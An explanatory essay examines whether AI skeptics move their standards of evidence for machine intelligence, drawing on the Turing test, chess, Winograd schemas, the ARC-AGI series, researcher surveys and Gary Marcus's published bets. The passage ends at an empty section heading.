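# Skeptics' standards of evidence for AI intelligence, and whether they can be satisfied

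## What are AI skeptics accused of, and what do they deny?

AI skeptics deny or doubt that present artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or any AI systems, are intelligent. Some are philosophers who hold that no computer could understand anything. Others build AI for a living and think current methods fall short. Their critics have long complained that skeptics ask for proof of machine intelligence, get it, and then ask for a different proof. Some critics conclude that skeptics hold their view as a matter of faith.

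In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that it does. They also criticized skeptics, saying a hypothesis that retreats before each new success has stopped being science and become a dogma of permanent doubt.

The systems they had in mind are large language models (LLMs), which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains how they work in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. An LLM is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of calculation. During training, it receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A second program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to give the missing word a higher probability. Developers repeat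 this over vast amounts of text, then train the model further to hold conversations, follow instructions and work through problems.

Chen and colleagues say that the best LLMs already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine with broad competence comparable to a human's. They use three grades of evidence, according to Erika Johnson's summary for their university, UC San Diego. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, at the level of the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In that test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In March 2025, other UC San Diego researchers found that judges identified GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real humans correctly. The middle grade is expert work, such as gold-medal scores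 at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues judge that LLMs have reached the first two grades.

### The charge as an argument

Spelled out, the accusation against skeptics has five steps:

1. Skeptics name a task and treat success at it as the standard for machine intelligence.
2. A machine succeeds at the task.
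3. The same skeptics still do not accept that the machine is intelligent, and they name a harder task.
4. This happens repeatedly, and nothing except the machine's success explains the change of task.
5. Therefore no task was ever the real standard, and the skeptics' belief does not depend on evidence.

The accusation rests on factual claims about what people said and what machines did, and any of them could be false. Naming a task doesn't always commit a skeptic to calling a machine intelligent once it succeeds. Someone who says that a machine that cannot plan a journey is not intelligent has made planning a necessary condition, and need not concede when a machine plans a journey. Only someone who said that success would be *enough* would be inconsistent in refusing to concede. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus draw this distinction explicitly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly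 exaggerated*, a reply to the *Nature* essay. They would expect a general intelligence to score well on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems, but they deny that a high score is sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

The success may also be less than it looks. Benchmark questions often end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, so the model can answer from memory. Mitchell's example is GPT-4, which did very well on programming problems published before 2021, its training cutoff, and much worse on later ones.

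The accusation of moving the goalposts also depends on whether the same person changed their standard. If one critic names chess and a different critic names scientific discovery thirty years later, nobody has changed a standard. A person who does change one may have a decent reason, because watching a machine pass the test showed them a way to pass that they had not thought of. Outsiders will find this hard to distinguish from evasion, and can separate the two only by checking the record of particular people and particular tests.

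Even if the record supported the first four steps, the conclusion would not quite follow, because a person can have a real standard and be bad at stating it. Chen and colleagues are in a similar position themselves. In passages that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they say that general intelligence has no bright-line test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They rely on clear cases, such as humans having it and pocket calculators lacking it.

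The essay's second complaint, which is easily confused with the first, is that skeptics apply a double standard. Chen and colleagues say that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs already supply. A skeptic could be guilty of this without ever moving the standard, by having set it too high for machines from the start.

### Three different denials

How well the charge of faith fits depends on what the skeptic is denying.

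The *performance objection* is that machines cannot do certain tasks, or cannot do them reliably or in new situations. Its best-known proponent is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. In their reply, he and his co-authors write that LLMs lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and need people to set up their tasks and correct the results. They also say that models that do well on tests perform worse in real settings that differ only modestly from those tests.

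Experiments bear directly on claims like these. Mitchell describes one in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of a boy's kiwis were smaller than average. All the models they tested did substantially worse. But such findings soon go out of date. A newer model may ignore the irrelevant remarks, and the result then no longer counts against current systems. Performance skeptics are therefore the most exposed to the charge, since they name tasks that machines may later do. They are also the easiest to refute with ordinary evidence. If a skeptic says which result would change his mind, and that result does change it, he was wrong but did not hold his view on faith.

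Mitchell, for example, presses the *mechanism objection*, the claim that machines get right answers by the wrong kind of process. She cites a neural network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, because doctors' images of malignant lesions often included one. A controlled experiment, in which researchers remove the ruler and see what happens, or an examination of the network's inner workings can help address that worry, but a better accuracy score cannot. Mitchell points out that psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design such controls, and that AI researchers have generally not adopted the practice.

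So a mechanism skeptic is being consistent when a new benchmark record doesn't change her mind. But her objection that AI uses "the wrong kind of process" means little until somebody describes the right kind. Without that description, she could keep rejecting one mechanism after another indefinitely. Mitchell does not seem to be doing this. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, reports her view that so-called reasoning models do not reason as humans do but are gradually improving where good data exist. She replied there that she would rather be thought of as a scientist than as a skeptic, and that a scientist's job is to test claims, especially their own.

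Many skeptics object both to how well AI systems perform and to how they reach their answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which LLMs and people judged the reliability of news sources. The final classifications often agreed, but people tended to withhold judgment when evidence was thin, while the models still gave confident answers. In the same essay, they also criticize the models' performance. Because they stated both objections from the outset, they would not be moving the standard if they responded to a new success with a point about mechanism, though a reader might think they were.

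The philosopher Edward Feser makes the *in-principle objection* that no computer program could be intelligent, whatever it does. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that programs respond only to the physical form of the symbols they process, never to their meaning. He compares AI to stage magic. We know the illusionists Penn and Teller are not performing real magic, however good they become, because sleight of hand is not the sort of method that could produce it. On this view, more data and better algorithms yield a more convincing simulation. Feser denies that he is offering a rival explanation of the evidence and calls his claim a conceptual point about the methods.

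No benchmark result could count against Feser's claim, and he does not pretend otherwise, but a philosophical argument could. One might ask whether brain cells, which also respond only to physical signals, would fail the same test, and if not, what makes the difference. The five-step charge largely does not apply to him, since he never offered a task as the standard and so never had to replace one. He would agree that no task was ever the real standard. Whether his confidence is faith depends on how good his argument is, and on whether any claim that rules out no observation is defective for that reason.

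### What counts as intelligence

People who disagree about whether a machine is intelligent may simply mean different things by the word. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also gave the definition a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments carry more weight. The result, Υ, is a single number, which makes intelligence a matter of degree. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure exists for finding K.

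In 2019 François Chollet, a former Google engineer, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what its makers built into it and how much experience it has had. He isn't trying to measure skill at any one task, however great. Chen and colleagues use a looser definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They require strong performance in each of a broad range of fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning.

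By Legg and Hutter's measure, a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else has a little intelligence, because it collects reward in one environment and hardly any in the rest. Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, so strength at chess alone doesn't count as intelligence. If programmers wrote the chess knowledge in, the program acquired no skill, and if it learned from millions of games against itself, it learned very inefficiently. Chen and colleagues class the program as a "narrow" intelligence, not a general one. Feser denies that it has any intelligence, which he takes to be the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He objects that Chen and colleagues assume what they need to prove when they count chess programs as intelligent at all.

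All of them could watch the same game and agree on every move. They could also agree on what LLMs can do. The breadth of those abilities impresses anyone who starts from the definition in *Nature*, but Chollet is much less impressed because the models needed so much text to acquire them.

Skeptics accuse believers of lowering the standard. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that believers later weakened it to mean good benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of economically useful work. They have a case against at least some believers. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI is already here. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building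 Nvidia at zero. Other definitions are more demanding. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others that AGI should match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A believer who picks among these definitions after seeing what the machines can do can be accused of moving the standard, just as skeptics are.

Intelligence is also different from usefulness, and both sides agree on this up to a point. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues treat profitability as a possible result of general intelligence, not as part of it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call present systems powerful and increasingly useful tools but deny that they have general intelligence. Yet they also cite, as evidence against general intelligence, an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66%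 over ten years. That inference holds only if a general intelligence would quickly affect economic output, and firms can be slow to change how they work even when a capable system is available.

Consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, is also separate from intelligence, since a chicken may well feel pain even though it can't do algebra. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses a set of indicators made for the purpose to estimate the probability of consciousness in LLMs from 2024, humans, chickens and ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s.

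### Where AI researchers stand

In the newest survey, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them said AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. It also reports that 52.4% thought a fundamental breakthrough was still necessary, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough. With so few respondents, chance alone could shift the 22.3% figure by about eight percentage points either way, even if Cybernews had chosen them at random.

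Only four people (3.9%) said that AGI is impossible, but that figure doesn't measure how many share Feser's view. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, so someone who believes a machine could do all that and still understand nothing would have to answer that AGI is possible.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published an earlier survey in March 2025, with 475 participants according to The Decoder. Over three-quarters of those who answered thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Comparing that figure with the 52.4% of October 2026 doesn't show that skepticism is fading, because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

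Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run surveys asking when there will be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. The answer was 2061 in the first survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest, which 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) cautions that only about 10% of those invited replied, and that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies. The wording of the question matters even more. When the same survey asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than for tasks, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, and adds that nobody has a track record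 of predicting AGI.

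## Has the standard moved each time a machine met it?

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. In *Machines Who Think* (2004), the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which other disciplines absorb each success, leaving AI researchers with the problems they haven't yet solved. Reading printed text, for instance, was once a core problem of AI and is now an ordinary function of office equipment. The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the best-known summary of the effect, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that people call a piece of intelligence mere computation as soon as someone works out how to do it.

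None of these remarks identifies a person who set a standard and withdrew it after a machine met it. Finding such people requires going through the tests one at a time.

### The Turing test

Turing meant success in his imitation game to count as evidence of intelligence. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, summarize his position: if people can't tell the machine from the human, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He expected that by then people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

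Jones and Bergen ran the experiment that produced the 73% figure for GPT-4.5. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Interrogators saw both conversations on a split screen and gave a verdict after at most five minutes. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages. Some of the LLMs received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly replies in under five words.

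| System | Share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent, and mostly they could. Turing's forecast required interrogators to be wrong only 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed the 30% threshold without any persona, and ELIZA came fairly close. If such a simple program can nearly reach a threshold, reaching it is not much evidence of intelligence.

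Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought no AI would be so rude. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something people expect an AI to know. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. But they don't think the model's persona was merely a trick, because the model had to seem more human than an actual person to win each game.

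Turing died in 1954, before any machine had passed his test, so he could not have changed his standard in response. Many people who dismiss the test today are repeating objections that critics published decades before a machine passed it. Jones and Bergen trace the worry that human judges are easily fooled back to 1964, and they cite a count of more than 800 claims and counterarguments in the debate. A critic who rejected the test in 1981 and still rejects it has kept the same standard. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* observes that GPT-4.5's pass barely made the news, and takes this as a sign of shifting goalposts. But the test had lost much of its authority long before 2025, which would explain the lack of coverage equally well.

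### Chess

The idea that chess requires intelligence came in large part from people who were trying to build intelligent machines. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

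IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined around 200 million positions a second and could not talk about poetry or any other subject. Hofstadter had already changed his mind. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He said that one could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

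Hofstadter moved his standard and gave a reason. In 1979 he claimed that only a generally intelligent machine could play unbeatable chess. Deep Blue refuted this by playing chess at that level while plainly lacking every other ability. He could have kept the claim only by declaring Deep Blue generally intelligent, which hardly anyone believed. Scientific American reports his view that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" to preserve humanity's distinction. He did so himself, but the refutation of his claim can explain the change without wounded pride.

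### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement for the Turing test. In one example, the machine reads that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and has to say what is too large. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque named such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. Testers show the machine one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a crude rule such as "pick the nearest noun" scores 50%. Levesque also ruled out pairs that word association would solve, such as one about whether a racecar or a school bus was going fast.

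Ernest Davis wrote most of the original collection of Winograd schemas, and in 2012 he, Levesque and Leora Morgenstern published an expanded account of the challenge. People usually score above 90%. The best of six programs at a 2016 competition scored 58%, and by November 2019 a language model had reached 90.1%.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes two claims that the challenge's proposers had made: that a system that solved the schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense and be able to reason with it, and that it could act intelligently in roughly the sense Turing had in mind. The paper says that good arguments supported both claims, but that both "turned out to be false". Its five authors include Davis, Morgenstern and Gary Marcus. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and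 colleagues, 2020), by the same five authors, came after the 90.1% result and still described the schemas as designed to require, in principle, a deep understanding of the text.

This case comes closest to supporting the accusation that skeptics move the standard. Skeptics of current AI had said that passing a test of working out what pronouns refer to would be enough. After a machine passed, they withdrew that claim in print and explained their mistake. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense for the task because people use it, but LLMs managed with patterns learned from enormous amounts of text.

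That explanation needs evidence that the common sense was missing, and Kocijan and colleagues offer some. In 2021 other researchers changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring, and the models' results dropped significantly. Models that chose the right answer often could not pick out the right explanation for it. But Kocijan and colleagues note that the 2021 study covered only models trained on this particular kind of problem. Findings about the models of that time are also weak evidence about those of 2026. Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test might have a system answer free-form questions about a long document, or carry out an unfamiliar task from verbal instructions. People now ask chatbots to do such things every day, but that doesn't show how reliably the chatbots succeed, and Kocijan and colleagues did not promise that success would settle the matter.

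Other skeptics had rejected the schemas from the start. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would only lead clever engineers to brute-force tricks that did nothing for understanding. At a conference in 2012, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked whether success on the schemas alone would really convince the proposers that a system was intelligent. Ed Hovy, another researcher, guessed that a smart graduate student could solve the challenge, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

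Kocijan and colleagues also say that nobody thought chess, checkers or Go was essential to building an intelligent agent, since most people are bad at these games and are no less intelligent because of it. The argument is sensible, but it oversimplifies the history, given what Newell, Shaw, Simon and Hofstadter had written about chess.

### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, published the first Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so memorizing answers shouldn't help. Two more versions followed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does well on all three.

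| Version | Released | What the solver must do | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from a few examples | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Infer and combine several rules, often in sequence | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Work out the rules and the goal of a game without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model |

In *ARC Prize 2024*, published that December, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues called the original ARC test the most important unsolved benchmark in the world. They said it sought to measure generalization to new tasks, "the essence of intelligence". The best score in that year's competition was 55.5%, against a target of 85%. Within weeks, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but said that passing the test did not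 amount to AGI, because o3 still failed some very easy puzzles.

Saying that a test measures progress toward general intelligence is a weaker claim than saying that a passing score proves it has arrived, and a target score for a prize is not a definition of AGI. Still, a reader who saw a test linked to "the essence of intelligence" could reasonably have expected more of a concession when a machine passed it. Chollet and his colleagues instead wrote a harder test, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the rapid progress of 2024 had shown the need for one. Taken alone, this matches the third step of the charge almost exactly.

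In Chollet's favor, his definition has stayed the same while the tests have changed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper with which his ARC Prize Foundation introduced the third version, still defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns any skill a human can learn. It also says outright that the gap between AI and people is "definitionally a moving target" and requires new versions of the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, finds that the tests have kept the same focus, with each version addressing weaknesses revealed by progress on the previous one.

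The other is that passing did change the verdict. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that reason step by step before answering have "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to deal with new problems, while LLMs without this step still do poorly on the 2019 puzzles. The foundation would not have conceded this if its standard had never depended on evidence. It does think the high scores on the first two versions overstate the models' ability, because it suspects the models had trained on vast numbers of similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's own number codes for colors, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the codes.

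The third version puts the solver in a small game on a 64-by-64 grid without explaining the controls or the goal. The score depends on how few moves the solver needs compared with people. In March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best AI systems scored below 1%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, each from a different harness, the software that passes a model its input and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out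 that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize admits it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It still declined to call Astra AGI, noting that it had said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not be proof. It says the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is messier. A copy of the foundation's leaderboard dated 22 November 2026 includes later models, with GPT-6.2 at 100% on the third version of the test and models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. It lists Astra at 99.95%, so these scores probably don't come from the Standard harness.

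The foundation designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so critics of the series could fairly object that a low score on the day of release reflects the choice of tasks and adds little evidence that machines lack intelligence. How long the tasks stay hard is more informative. The first version lasted about five years before a model passed 85%, the second lasted fifteen months at most, and the third lasted less than six months, if one accepts the Provider Adapter result. Designers are finding it harder to think of things that ordinary people can do and machines can't, as one would expect if Chollet's gap were closing.

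For its next generation of tests, ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own successors. Few people could do either. If those become the test, the standard really will have moved, because almost anyone can do the tasks used so far.

Believers dispute test results too. In July 2026 OpenAI found Sol's low score on the third version puzzling, given that the model had solved open problems in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the shortfall to the harness. OpenAI may well have been right, since Astra's two scores show how much the harness matters. But it had strong prior confidence in its model and went looking for a fault in the test, much as a skeptic does after a machine passes. Claims for Astra also went further than the test's designers would.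 At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

### Who moved

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, gave a well-known version of the charge that the standard moves each time a machine meets it in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*. His examples are conversation, chess, Winograd schemas, art, mathematical proof and protein folding. Turing is the only person he names in this history, and he refers to the others as "scientists", "people" and "we".

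Skeptics as a group can appear to raise their standard even if no individual skeptic does. If a hundred skeptics had each chosen a different task in 1990 as their test and never changed it, each would concede and leave the group when a machine mastered their task. The remaining skeptics would be those whose tasks were still undone, so the group would ask for something harder every decade. An observer who didn't keep track of individuals would conclude that the skeptics were moving the goalposts.

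The record of individual skeptics is mixed. Hofstadter withdrew his claim about chess and explained why. Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus withdrew theirs about Winograd schemas and explained why at length. Hofstadter never accepted the schemas as a test, so he had no such claim to withdraw.

Chollet has raised his estimate of AI progress. In a 2024 podcast interview, he called LLMs a dead end for reaching AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years, as Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. After Astra's results, he said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his AGI forecast, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Marcus has said that Astra might satisfy one or two of the ten criteria he drew up with Miles Brundage, according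 to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

However, all of these people publish, and published retractions usually come with reasons. Someone who once told friends that a computer would have to write a decent poem to count as intelligent, and who forgot about that standard around 2023, has left no record. The cases on record therefore probably make skeptics look more conscientious than they are on average.

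### Why standards move

Alexander offers three explanations for the pattern. One is that intelligence has turned out to be surprisingly easy to mimic. His example is ELIZA, and Deep Blue arguably fits too. If this is right, a machine that passes a test should do badly on closely related tasks that require the same ability. That is fairly easy to check, and a machine that did well on those tasks would refute the explanation.

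Another explanation is human pride, which would make people refuse to call any machine intelligent whatever it did. Santoro and Monin (2023) investigated something close to this in five studies with 5,111 participants. They first sorted human traits into those people think AI shares, such as using logic or language, and those people think are distinctively human, such as having a personality or beliefs. According to Stanford's business school, about 800 people in the main experiment read an article, half about advances in AI and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human traits such as personality, morality and relationships.

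With about 400 people in each group, an experiment has a good chance of detecting a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, so detecting one does not by itself mean that people's views shifted much. People also gave their ratings just after reading, and any change may not last. In their account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people will eventually get used to AI advances and stop revising their idea of what makes us human. A related study, *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, looked at how exposure to ChatGPT affects which attributes people consider *uniquely* human, rather than which they consider essential, so it isn't a direct replication.

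The larger difficulty is that being human and being intelligent are different things. Someone can decide that kindness matters more to being human than logic does and still grant that a machine reasons well. The participants had not set a standard for machine intelligence, so they could not abandon one. The experiment makes it more plausible that pride influences some people's standards, but it can't show whether pride influenced Hofstadter or Davis. Pride also doesn't explain why critics rejected the Turing test and the Winograd schemas while machines were still failing them.

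Considering the whole history, Alexander leans toward his remaining explanation, that intelligence consists of parts that are not themselves intelligent. Once people see how a system works, they find search, statistics or pattern matching, and the impression of intelligence disappears. Brooks was complaining about the same reaction. If Alexander's explanation is right, though, it undermines the skeptic's reasoning. A complete account of how brain cells produce a proof or a joke would presumably be just as disappointing, so anyone who refuses to call a machine intelligent because they understand how it works would have to say the same of people once neuroscience provided that account.

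A fourth explanation is that the test was a poor measure, which only a pass could reveal. In people, certain abilities occur together. A person who plays superb chess can also hold a conversation, and a person who resolves pronouns correctly also knows that large things don't fit into small ones. Testers measured one ability and inferred the others, a method that works for people but had no track record with machines. On this account, Hofstadter, Davis and Morgenstern were correcting a mistake about measurement. Unlike the mimicry explanation, this one leaves open how intelligent the machine is, since the test couldn't measure that.

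A skeptic could abuse this explanation by declaring every test a poor measure the moment a machine passes it. To use it fairly, a skeptic needs evidence, apart from the pass itself, that the machine lacks the rest of the bundle. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, and the language models that solved Winograd schemas in 2019 did much worse once researchers changed the conditions. Such evidence is thinner for ARC-AGI-3. The lower score with the Standard harness is some evidence, since ARC Prize says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The foundation also points to what the games leave out, but it has not yet shown an open-ended task that ordinary people manage and Astra fails. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the foundation with Chollet, accordingly wrote only that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports.

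## What have skeptics said would change their minds, and have any changed them?

Hofstadter gave his reasons for dropping chess as a test only after a machine had succeeded at it, and the researchers who proposed the Winograd schemas did the same with theirs, so readers have to take part of each explanation on trust. A condition that a skeptic writes down beforehand is easier to check. Gary Marcus has published several, usually as offers to bet.

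In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. A day later Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him $100,000 that he was wrong. Marcus took AGI to mean an intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do five things:

- watch a movie and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
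- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

If AI managed three of them, Musk would win. Within days other people had raised the stake, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the offer in Fortune, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk had still not replied a week after the first letter. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three tasks. He called this a clarification, and it does follow from the word "general", but it also makes the bet harder for him to lose.

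### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI after six years. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out their terms. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

| Task | Version in Marcus's 2022 list |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new movie without reading reviews, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Same task, with fewer requirements |
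| 2. Do much the same for new novels | Same task, without the ban on reviews |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious fabrications | None |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | None |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | None |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Same |
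| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human involvement | None |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement | None |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | None |
| 10. Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Same, but later narrowed |

Marcus stakes $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. Marcus would come out ahead on average with just a 10% chance, so his acceptance is weak evidence of how confident he is, and the terms include a warning against reading it that way. Both men promised to donate their full stakes to charity whoever wins. The loser doesn't get to choose the charity and loses some reputation.

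Marcus and Brundage left out the cooking task because it depends on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. They also made the proof task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to it. It now covers only proofs that rest on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or on results that can be proved from those in a few pages. The six tasks without a 2022 version come from lists Marcus published in 2023 and 2024.

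Overall, Marcus's standard rose. In 2022 three tasks out of five were enough, and none required more skill than a competent specialist has. Under the 2024 terms, a machine that does the seven other tasks must still produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. Forecasts on Metaculus reflected the difference. In early 2025 forecasters on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed tasks before 2030, on a question that seems to use the 2022 list.

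*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection is fair if the tasks are meant as requirements for AGI, since hardly any human could do tasks 7 to 9. But Marcus and Brundage agreed only that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. A machine could do fewer than eight and still be as generally intelligent as most people, so Marcus could win the bet without showing that AGI had not arrived. Forrester reports that Marcus used the ten tasks in September 2026 to dispute that AGI had arrived, although he had also helped develop a separate definition of it. If he now treats the tasks as requirements, he is holding machines to a higher standard of general intelligence than people.

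### How the ten tasks stand

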